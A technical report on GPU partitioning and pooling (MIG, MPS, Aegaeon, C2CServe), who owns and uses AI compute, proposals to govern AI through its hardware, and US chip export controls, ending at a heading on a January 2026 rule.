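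Small programs waste much of their turn because they cannot use the whole chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time on different processors within the chip, and the operator can cap each program's share. The programs still share the caches and memory bandwidth (Ting, Chou and colleagues, 2025, *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs*), so one that reads a lot of memory, such as a program generating text, slows the others. A serious fault in one program can also stop the others, which makes MPS better suited to programs from a single organisation than to those from unrelated users.

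Green Contexts, a newer NVIDIA feature, reserves specific processors for each program but also leaves memory shared. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. When two programs running on separate processors together reached the chip's power limit of about 20 watts, the clock speed dropped to nearly half its maximum and both programs slowed down.

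### What MIG divides

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware. Each partition, which NVIDIA calls an instance, has its own processors, cache, memory and memory bandwidth. NVIDIA offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, with up to seven partitions per chip.

The processors come in groups called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The GPU in NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper chip has 132 SMs and 96 GB of HBM. The table shows the partition sizes that Luo and colleagues list for this GPU. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the largest version of Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 70B whose parameters fit in each partition.

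| Partitions | Memory each (GB) | SMs each | Bandwidth each (TB/s) | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 132 | 4.0 | 70B at 8 bits |
| 2 | 48 | 56 | 2.0 | 70B at 4 bits |
| 3 | 24 | 28 | 1.0 | 8B at 16 bits |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 1.0 | 8B at 16 bits |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 0.5 | 8B at 8 bits |

(Elsewhere, Luo and colleagues give the whole chip 8 TB/s. That is probably a mistake, since the figures from Lin's study of Grace Hopper imply 3.6.)

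Seven partitions have 112 SMs and 84 GB of memory in total, which leaves 15 percent of the GPU's SMs and an eighth of its memory unused. This is partly because MIG divides the memory into eight slices but the SMs into seven. Four partitions of 24 GB use all the memory but only 64 SMs, fewer than half.

At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB for its parameters, so it does not fit on a whole GH200 GPU, let alone a partition. Apart from whole GPUs, the largest partition in NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* is half of a newer chip, the B200. It has 90 GB, which is also too little. At 4 bits, the parameters need only 35 GB and fit on half a GH200. This leaves 13 GB for the KV cache, enough for 19 conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

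Llama 3 8B at 4 bits fits on the smallest partition. The remaining 8 GB can hold 30 conversations of 2,000 tokens, and each user gets about 42 tokens per second. Seven such partitions could serve 210 users, but an undivided GPU could serve about 350 at the same speed, because it stores the model only once and leaves no memory unassigned. Partitions therefore reduce capacity when many people use one model, but they make sense when customers want different models or need protection from one another.

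### How well MIG isolates its users

A program on one partition of a multi-instance GPU (MIG) can slow programs on other partitions by overloading hardware they share. Ting and colleagues note that partitions share the PCIe link to the CPU, and cite a study that found they also share the last-level TLB, a cache that records where data is located in memory. AWS therefore slightly overstates the isolation in *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* when it tells customers that a workload on one partition cannot affect a workload on another.

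Martín and colleagues measured the effect on an A100, the generation before the H100. They ran two copies of an image-recognition model, the first at the highest rate it could sustain alone and the second at a gradually increasing rate, and counted how often the first copy missed its deadline. With a medium-sized model, the first copy missed deadlines most often without MPS or MIG, much less often with MPS, and almost never with MIG. With a large model, it missed a few even with MIG once the second copy ran fast enough.

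MIG also protects data better than MPS. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) credits it with shielding customers from side-channel attacks, in which another user of the same GPU infers secrets from timing or similar clues. This protection may have gaps because the slices share a TLB. MIG also does not hide data from the provider. That requires confidential computing, a set of encryption features discussed again under checks on how chips are used.

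The overhead of MIG seems to be small. Martín and colleagues found that an A100 set up as a single MIG partition was only slightly slower than one with MIG off. They also compared a partition of three compute slices with the whole chip. On the smaller partition, four of their six models lost between 9 and 20 percent of their maximum rate, and the two largest lost nothing. They attribute this to arithmetic limiting the larger models, but models limited by arithmetic should slow down most when they have fewer processors. In another test, the speed of one of those two models fell roughly in proportion to the size of its partition. The results for the three-slice partition are therefore hard to interpret, and they may not apply to language models, whose speed at generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

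### Gaps that no partition fits

NVIDIA allows only certain partition sizes, which it calls profiles. On the 80 GB H100, a 2g.20gb partition has two compute slices and 20 GB of memory. Partitions can have one, two, three, four or seven compute slices, so a job that needs five has to take the whole GPU.

Partitions can also start only at certain positions. If the memory slices are numbered 0 to 7, a partition with four compute slices has to start at 0, one with three at 0 or 4, and one with two at 0, 2 or 4. Zambianco and colleagues give the example of a GPU that is empty except for one small partition at position 1, which has plenty of free space but cannot accept a partition with four compute slices. Ting and colleagues found that NVIDIA's software places the first two-slice partition at position 4 to avoid this. Gaps still open up when jobs end at different times, a problem known as fragmentation.

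Better placement recovers some of the lost capacity. Zambianco and colleagues score each GPU by how many possible partitions its current jobs block, and put each new job where the score rises least. Under heavy load, this method fitted in about 10 percent more jobs than other methods on roughly the same number of GPUs. Ting and colleagues also move running jobs to close gaps, and finished a list of jobs 13 to 35 percent sooner than their baselines. A cloud provider may not be able to move running jobs, because doing so can interrupt a customer's program, and Zambianco and colleagues rule out moves for that reason.

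Two studies differ on whether an operator can change the partitions while jobs are running, but they can both be right because one describes what the GPU allows and the other describes how a common cluster tool works. According to Ting and colleagues, an operator can remove an idle partition and create new ones while other jobs on the GPU continue. Kim, Yeom and Kim (2025), in *Flex-MIG*, report that NVIDIA's management software for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, needs the whole GPU to be idle. The change took 100 to 120 seconds in their tests.

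Operators may benefit from changing a GPU's partitions as demand varies. In *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs*, Lipe, Karia and colleagues (2025) simulated a single A100 over a day of varying demand and let a program choose among twelve partition layouts. On a combined measure of energy use and lateness, the program did 31 percent better than a fixed layout and 26 percent better than changing the layout twice a day.

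### Why partitions rarely train large models

Renting hundreds of MIG partitions is a poor substitute for renting a cluster for training large models. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 12 GB partition can hold the training state of a model with at most 750 million parameters, before counting intermediate results. A larger model would have to be spread over many partitions, which is slow because partitions cannot exchange data over NVLink or directly over PCIe, even when they are on the same GPU. Large training runs also keep whole GPUs busy, so dividing them among users would recover little idle capacity.

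Flex-MIG, software built by Kim and colleagues, lets one job use several GPU partitions. It divides every GPU into partitions of the smallest size and never changes that layout. The partitions exchange data through the server's CPU memory. NVIDIA's communication library identifies GPUs by their PCIe address, so it normally treats two partitions of one GPU as the same device and stops. Kim and colleagues changed the library to give each partition its own identity.

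Researchers compared Flex-MIG with a system that repartitions GPUs on demand and with one that uses a fixed mix of sizes. Flex-MIG finished a whole list of jobs up to 17 percent sooner. In the training tests, individual jobs took about 4 percent longer to run than with repartitioning on demand, but they spent 11 percent less time waiting to start.

These results come from a simulator based on measurements from a server with two A100s. Kim and colleagues excluded large language models, and the largest models they tested, such as BERT-Base, have around a hundred million parameters. Flex-MIG could help a university or company fit many small training jobs onto shared GPUs, but partitions on different servers would still have to communicate over the network.

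### vGPU software

vGPU is NVIDIA's software for giving several VMs a share of the same GPU, and NVIDIA offers it in two forms. A MIG-backed vGPU is a MIG partition assigned to a VM, with the isolation described above. Time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the processors and require the operator to switch MIG off. Each VM gets a fixed amount of memory, so a neighbour cannot use it up as it can with basic time-slicing, but a busy neighbour can still slow it down.

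AMD's counterpart, MxGPU, uses SR-IOV, an industry standard that lets one physical device appear to VMs as several. AMD's MI300X can also be partitioned in hardware into up to eight parts, one for each of its processor chiplets.

### Pooling many models

A provider that runs the models itself can share GPUs among customers without giving any of them part of a chip. Customers send prompts, and the provider's software decides which GPU processes each one. Since customers cannot run their own programs on the GPU, they have far fewer ways to interfere with one another. They may still have to wait when many models are in demand at once.

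The simplest form of pooling keeps several models in memory, but an 80 GB GPU has room for only two models with 14 billion parameters at 16 bits. Other systems load a model when a request arrives and remove it after the answer. Xiang and colleagues show why this helps less than one might expect. If requests arrive at random, the average number of models in use at any moment is

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

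where M is the number of models, λ the requests per second for each model and T the seconds needed to answer one. The term e^(−λT) is the chance that a model has received no request in the last T seconds. In Alibaba's data, each rarely used model received a request about every 27 seconds and took nearly 17 seconds to answer it. So about 46 of every 100 models are in use at any time, and a system that waits for each answer to finish can share a GPU between little more than two models.

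Aegaeon, the system Xiang and colleagues built for Alibaba, can switch models in the middle of an answer. It moves the unfinished answer's KV cache to CPU memory, loads another model, writes some tokens for a different user and later resumes the first answer. Users may not notice, because the service can hold back tokens it has already written and release them steadily during the pause. Without optimisation, a switch could take tens of seconds. Aegaeon removes 97 percent of that overhead, partly by keeping the serving software running between models instead of restarting it. In tests it shared each GPU among up to seven models and handled 2 to 2.5 times as many requests as the earlier systems ServerlessLLM and MuxServe.

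Alibaba then tried Aegaeon in Model Studio for more than three months, with tens of models that had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues report that the GPUs needed for these models fell from 1,192 to 213, a cut of 82 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, the GPUs were H20s, which NVIDIA makes for the Chinese market. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since announced that Model Studio uses the system's core technologies.

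The headline in Tom's Hardware adds that the system "lets 213 GPUs perform like 1,192", which is easy to misread. Aegaeon saves hardware that would otherwise wait for requests. It does not make a GPU faster, so a model that already keeps its GPUs busy would gain little. If Alibaba made the same saving on all the GPUs reserved for its least-used models, it would free about 15 percent of the fleet described earlier. That is over 4,000 GPUs, but much less than 82 percent of the fleet. The figures also come from Alibaba itself.

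### Running large models on small partitions

Luo and colleagues built C2CServe, a system that combines pooling with MIG. It keeps the parameters of many models in the GH200's CPU memory, and each GPU partition reads them over NVLink-C2C as it calculates. The partition's own HBM holds only the KV cache and intermediate results. A model can therefore be much larger than its partition's HBM, and a partition can switch models without copying parameters into HBM.

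Ordinary matrix multiplication programs work badly in this arrangement because they load the same parameters several times. In one test, loading each block of parameters once and finishing all the work that needs it reduced traffic over the link from 5.37 GB to 0.13 GB and the time from 16.4 to 4.0 milliseconds. But this method uses HBM more heavily because it repeatedly updates partial results there. With seven partitions, each has only an eighth of the HBM bandwidth, and the method was slower than the ordinary one. C2CServe splits every multiplication between the two methods and adjusts the split while it runs, depending on whether the link or the HBM is busier.

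Luo and colleagues tested C2CServe on a GH200 with real request patterns. They report that it starts a model from disk up to 7.1 times faster than Aegaeon, but only 1.15 to 1.37 times faster than ServerlessLLM for models without experts. When the parameters were already in CPU memory, C2CServe changed models in 50 milliseconds, compared with 119 for Aegaeon and 1,700 for ServerlessLLM. It could also run Llama 70B at 16 bits, whereas the other two systems ran out of memory.

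The shared link limits this approach because it carries only about 450 GB per second to the GPU. Reading 140 GB of parameters therefore takes at least 0.31 seconds, so each user of the 70B model gets at most about three tokens per second. If seven partitions sharing the link each ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each user would get about four tokens per second. Sharing the link also weakens the isolation that MIG normally provides. When Luo and colleagues ran two models side by side, total output was 28 to 42 percent lower than the sum of the models' outputs when run alone, with larger losses for larger models. C2CServe therefore suits models that are rarely used, while heavily used models are better kept in HBM.

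### What a bill reveals about the hardware

Providers can charge for shared GPUs by the slice, by the hour or by the token. None of these units accounts for all the hardware involved, which makes it harder to apply any rule on how much computing power a customer may rent. The same problem arises with limits on remote access.

A price per slice is based on the customer's partition and doesn't account for the capacity lost in dividing the chip. The smallest partition of a GH200 GPU is nominally a seventh of its compute, but it has only 12 percent of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs). With a system like C2CServe, the customer also uses a lot of CPU memory and a share of the link between the CPU and GPU, both of which are outside the partition.

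Users who rent hardware by the hour pay for the time they have it, regardless of what it does. In one hour, an H100 can perform anywhere from zero operations to about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, the total at its peak 16-bit speed.

A price per token is based on output and doesn't show what hardware was used. Writing a token with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 50 times as many operations as with Llama 3 8B, and the hardware can vary greatly even for the same model. A Model Studio customer could have bought the same number of tokens before and after the Aegaeon trial without being able to tell from the token count that Alibaba was using 213 GPUs instead of 1,192.

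## Who holds the chips, and why governance proposals target them

Large clusters are hard to hide, though a customer's bill is a poor guide to the hardware behind it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses facts like this to argue for regulating AI through its hardware. Several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such regulation would affect.

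### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a good target for regulation:

- It is detectable, because large clusters need large buildings and a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speeds.
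- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies dominate several of the steps.

Data, algorithms and model weights differ from chips because people can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Any number of people can use the same algorithm at once, but a chip that is busy with one person's calculation cannot do another's. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input, including researchers' talent, "high" on any.

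Control of hardware would let a government see who can train large models, direct chips towards uses it favours, and cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also expect governments to regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products, but consider such rules insufficient because running one copy of a model takes little hardware and thieves can steal the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, runs on a single server with eight B300s, whereas training even the smaller DeepSeek-V3 took 2,048 GPUs.

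The argument applies to large, general models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under 1/300 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. A specialised model trained with that little compute could be dangerous without needing a cluster anyone would notice. Sastry and colleagues also concede that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. They expect the most capable models to keep needing the largest clusters, as long as more compute continues to produce better models.

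### Finding, withholding and counting chips

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues. At that rate, the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. So detection works much better for the largest clusters than for smaller ones that can still train a good model. Training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo could make detection harder by spreading a run over several sites, although Google's published tests only cover models with up to 12 billion parameters.

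Outside observers still have only partial data on AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that its database of large AI data centres covers only a minority of the world's estimated AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because information about them is limited. Satellite images cannot show what the chips in a building are calculating, so a regulator needs the owner's cooperation to find out.

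Cloud companies can cut off access to chips most easily, because they can close a customer's account. A seller loses that control once the chip ships. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. One of its two methods starts from allegations that chips left the legal supply chain, and adjusts for false reports and undiscovered cases. The other starts from the vendors who sell smuggled chips in China and the volumes they handle. The two results overlap substantially. The median, 660,000, is about 3 percent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then, so some chips got through but the controls still kept most out, which would not have been possible with published model weights.

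The claim that compute is easy to quantify needs the most qualification. Counting chips is simple, but the total for a mix of chips depends on the unit. Epoch AI now supplements the H100-equivalent with a second index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit speed and 4.6-fold by the new index. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips make up half of the total by peak speed, but 73 percent by the new index.

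The new index is also imperfect. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicted. A law can prescribe one unit that companies can calculate exactly, but for any particular job that unit will overstate the performance of some chips and understate that of others.

### A short list of suppliers

The supply chain is the best supported of the four properties. Most of the shares in the table come from *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* by the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the share for all contract chipmaking, which is an estimate by the research firm TrendForce. The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research, and the cloud share comes from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026).

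| Stage | Leading companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Arm | over 60% together |
| Design of GPUs for AI | NVIDIA | over 80% |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Manufacture of AI accelerators | TSMC | 99% (2024) |
| Contract manufacture of all chips | TSMC | 72.5% (Q2 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% (Q2 2026) |
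| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 74% together (2023) |

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, has sold EUV machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other companies design, and says that 99 percent of accelerators are made with its technology.

NVIDIA's share counts only GPUs, so it leaves out Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs had a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of all AI compute sold. A rule that covered only NVIDIA would therefore miss a good deal of hardware, including much of Google's.

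Shares can also shift quickly within a small group. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market fell from 64 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 percent a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent. The same three companies still supplied practically all of the market, so a regulator who dealt with all three would have kept the same coverage.

New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because factories take years to build. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026. It argues that the shortage gives the US more leverage over where chips go. But ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. The US can pressure their governments, but it needs their cooperation to control the whole supply chain.

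### Who owns the chips

Who owns an AI chip, who uses it and where it is are separate questions, but people often confuse them when debating who "has" the world's AI compute. For example, a developer in San Francisco may use chips in Indiana that belong to a company in Seattle.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five US companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

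Epoch AI works out these shares by converting chip makers' reported revenue into numbers of chips, then assigning the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chip makers often record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone can use them. A significant minority of the chips fall into an "Other" category, for customers that are not large cloud companies, frontier AI developers or Chinese buyers. Outside investors may also partly own some of the compute counted under one company's name.

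### Who uses them

The next table shows how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
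| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A law requiring owners of large clusters to register them would therefore apply to Microsoft and Amazon but mostly not to OpenAI and Anthropic. A law on developers of large models would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not CoreWeave.

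Chips can also change users without moving. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. A register of chip owners would need no update, even though the deal gave a different developer control over what the chips compute.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Research had a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the research compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator who examines only each model's final run would therefore see a small part of what a developer does with its chips.

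The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming a mix of NVIDIA models. If OpenAI's figure includes power for cooling, the number of chips could be up to 30 percent lower. OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate. The press reported that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily over the year, that comes to about $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, not far from the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800.

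The other estimates are less certain. The one for Anthropic relies partly on a competitor's guess, taken from an internal OpenAI memo. Google and Meta own plenty of chips, but they also use them for cloud customers, advertising and video recommendations. The intervals for those two are so wide because neither company publishes how much its AI laboratory gets.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38 percent. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share is 51 percent. The share was therefore probably less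 than half, but a plausible change in the assumed installation time could put it slightly above half.

The rest of the chips run recommendation systems, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the models of smaller developers. Rules aimed at the five largest developers would leave all of this alone, which may be exactly what a regulator wants. The share outside their hands may shrink, however. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total only tripled. A developer's share after t years is

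share = s × (a ÷ w)^t

where s is its share today, a its own yearly growth factor and w the world's. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic starting with 20 percent between them, and growing fourfold a year in a world that grows threefold. They would reach 40 percent after about two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because growth at that rate would soon cost more than anyone is likely to spend.

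### Where they are

A data centre is subject to the courts and inspectors of the country it is in. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

The US share of new AI compute is rising. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, relays Epoch AI figures showing that the US received 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number over the whole period, but they were slower on average.

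Estimates for China vary mainly because they count different things. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought or made at home just over 5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a million. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.7 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 2.8 million, but includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within a factor of ten.

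Rented access also makes it harder for regulators to tell from a machine's location where its users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of the machines in its database over the cloud, so the country that hosts a machine may not be the one that benefits from it.

### Public compute and the compute divide

Companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total capacity of private machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while that of public machines grew by 1.8. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* reports that in May 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan is also mainly for work on US nuclear weapons, so few AI researchers can use it.

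Three public programmes try to give researchers more access:

- The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, offers US researchers time on government supercomputers and on hardware that companies contribute.
- EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and European countries, pays for shared supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips.
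- The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GH200s.

A GH200 counts as about one H100, so JUPITER has 1.4 percent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and Isambard-AI has 0.3 percent. At the speed Meta achieved, JUPITER could still train Llama 3.1 405B in about eight weeks, and Isambard-AI could do it in about eight months. But either run would shut out every other project on a machine that is meant to be shared.

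Sastry and colleagues call the gap between industry and universities the "compute divide". A university laboratory with one server of eight H100s would need about seven years to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, again at Meta's speed. The same laboratory can download a finished model of that size and study it in an afternoon. The divide therefore restricts academic research on how large models learn much more than research on how they behave. CNAS warns that rising chip prices could widen the divide, and recommends that Congress give NAIRR significantly more money.

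Access to chips differs even more between countries than between institutions. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža, reports a University of Oxford analysis that found only 33 countries had data centres capable of training or running AI models. Only 24 had the kind of hardware needed to train advanced models. The analysis seems to cover cloud data centres, so it may miss countries whose only accelerators are at a university or in a company's private cluster.

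A country without chips can still buy access to AI models, and the OECD expects such countries to gain in productivity. But they depend on foreign suppliers for that access and have little protection if those suppliers raise prices, cut off service or come under export controls.

### What concentration makes easier

Compute governance is practical largely because ownership of the chips is concentrated. A regulator could find out who rents most of the large clusters outside China by asking perhaps a dozen companies. Tracking thousands of owners would take far more staff and intrude on far more people.

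Concentrated ownership of chips also gives those few companies power over others who need them. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and rents some of it to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. The OECD warns that companies in this position could favour their own products, bundle services or give selected partners better access. It describes these risks as persistent and expects them to grow.

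So far, concentrated ownership of hardware has not prevented competition between models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Developers can compete without owning chips as long as the owners rent to them on reasonable terms. Rental terms therefore matter more than the 71 percent itself, and owners have most reason to put their own needs first when chips are severely short.

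Sastry and colleagues also warn that central control over compute could help a state suppress dissent, or let large companies influence the rules in their own favour. Monitoring what customers calculate could expose private data and trade secrets, and attackers might hijack a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. The researchers recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controlled hardware regularly, and reserving controls on compute for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

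Competition policy can work against this kind of oversight. In its work on AI infrastructure, the OECD suggests that competition authorities should support public compute and open-source technology so that more companies can enter the market. With more cloud companies, regulators would have more places to check, and they cannot control model weights that have been published. Public supercomputers avoid most of this conflict because the state already knows where they are and who has an account.

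## Export limits on the chips themselves

The United States has aimed its hardware controls most directly at China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the fastest AI chips there, and for most of that time the Commerce Department's default was to refuse. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that such chips could help China modernise its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance. The controls also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the US claims authority over certain foreign goods produced with American technology, software or tools.

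### Total processing performance

BIS measures the speed of a chip as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. TPP uses only dense speeds. At 16 bits, the H100's dense speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits because the speed doubles and the bit length halves.

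Some chips have a different TPP in each number format, and the highest one applies under the export rules. The B300's TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits. It therefore counts as 3.4 H100s under the rules, but as 2.3 in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern transistors. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres and has a performance density of about 19. Without this measure, a company could split one fast design into several small chips, each with a TPP below the limit, and a buyer could combine them.

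### Chips designed to fit the limits

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a speed of at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP and external connections totaling at least 600 GB per second. NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB per second. NVIDIA slowed the links to 400 GB per second, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

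DeepSeek had to work around the H800's slow links to train V3. The export limit made training harder for Chinese developers, but it did not keep them from training a very good model.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on links and added one on performance density. Chips for data centres now needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Lighter controls applied to other chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The A800 and H800 were far over these limits. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to stop buyers from getting chips through them.

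NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Its processor was as large as the H100's, but NVIDIA disabled most of the arithmetic capacity, which lowered the density to 2.9. Both figures were just below their bands. But neither measure included memory, and NVIDIA gave the H20 96 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, more than the H100 has.

In December 2024, BIS began to control HBM sold separately from processors. Chinese chip designers had been buying HBM abroad and packaging it with their own processors. The control covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers about 670 GB per second from a little over 100 square millimetres, or about 6 GB per second per square millimetre, so the control covers practically all HBM. It does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could go on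 selling the H20.

In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to export the H20 and any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

### Why memory bandwidth matters for inference

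The H20 is poor at training but very good at generating text. In the example from the section on serving, which uses Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits with conversations of 2,000 tokens, an H100 has room for 15 conversations at once and generates about 630 tokens per second. An H20 has room for 39. Reading the parameters and all 39 caches takes 24 milliseconds at 4 TB/s, which gives about 1,600 tokens per second. So the H20 can generate about two and a half times as much text as the H100 with 15 percent of the TPP.

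The H20's weakness is prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. At its peak speed, an H20 takes almost a second to read a prompt of 2,000 tokens, compared with 0.14 seconds for an H100. An operator with both kinds of chip could use the H100s to read prompts and the H20s to generate answers.

A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training but leaves much of inference unrestricted. This was less of a problem in 2022, but inference has since grown to about half of OpenAI's compute, and reinforcement learning has made text generation part of training.

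### The January 2026 rule

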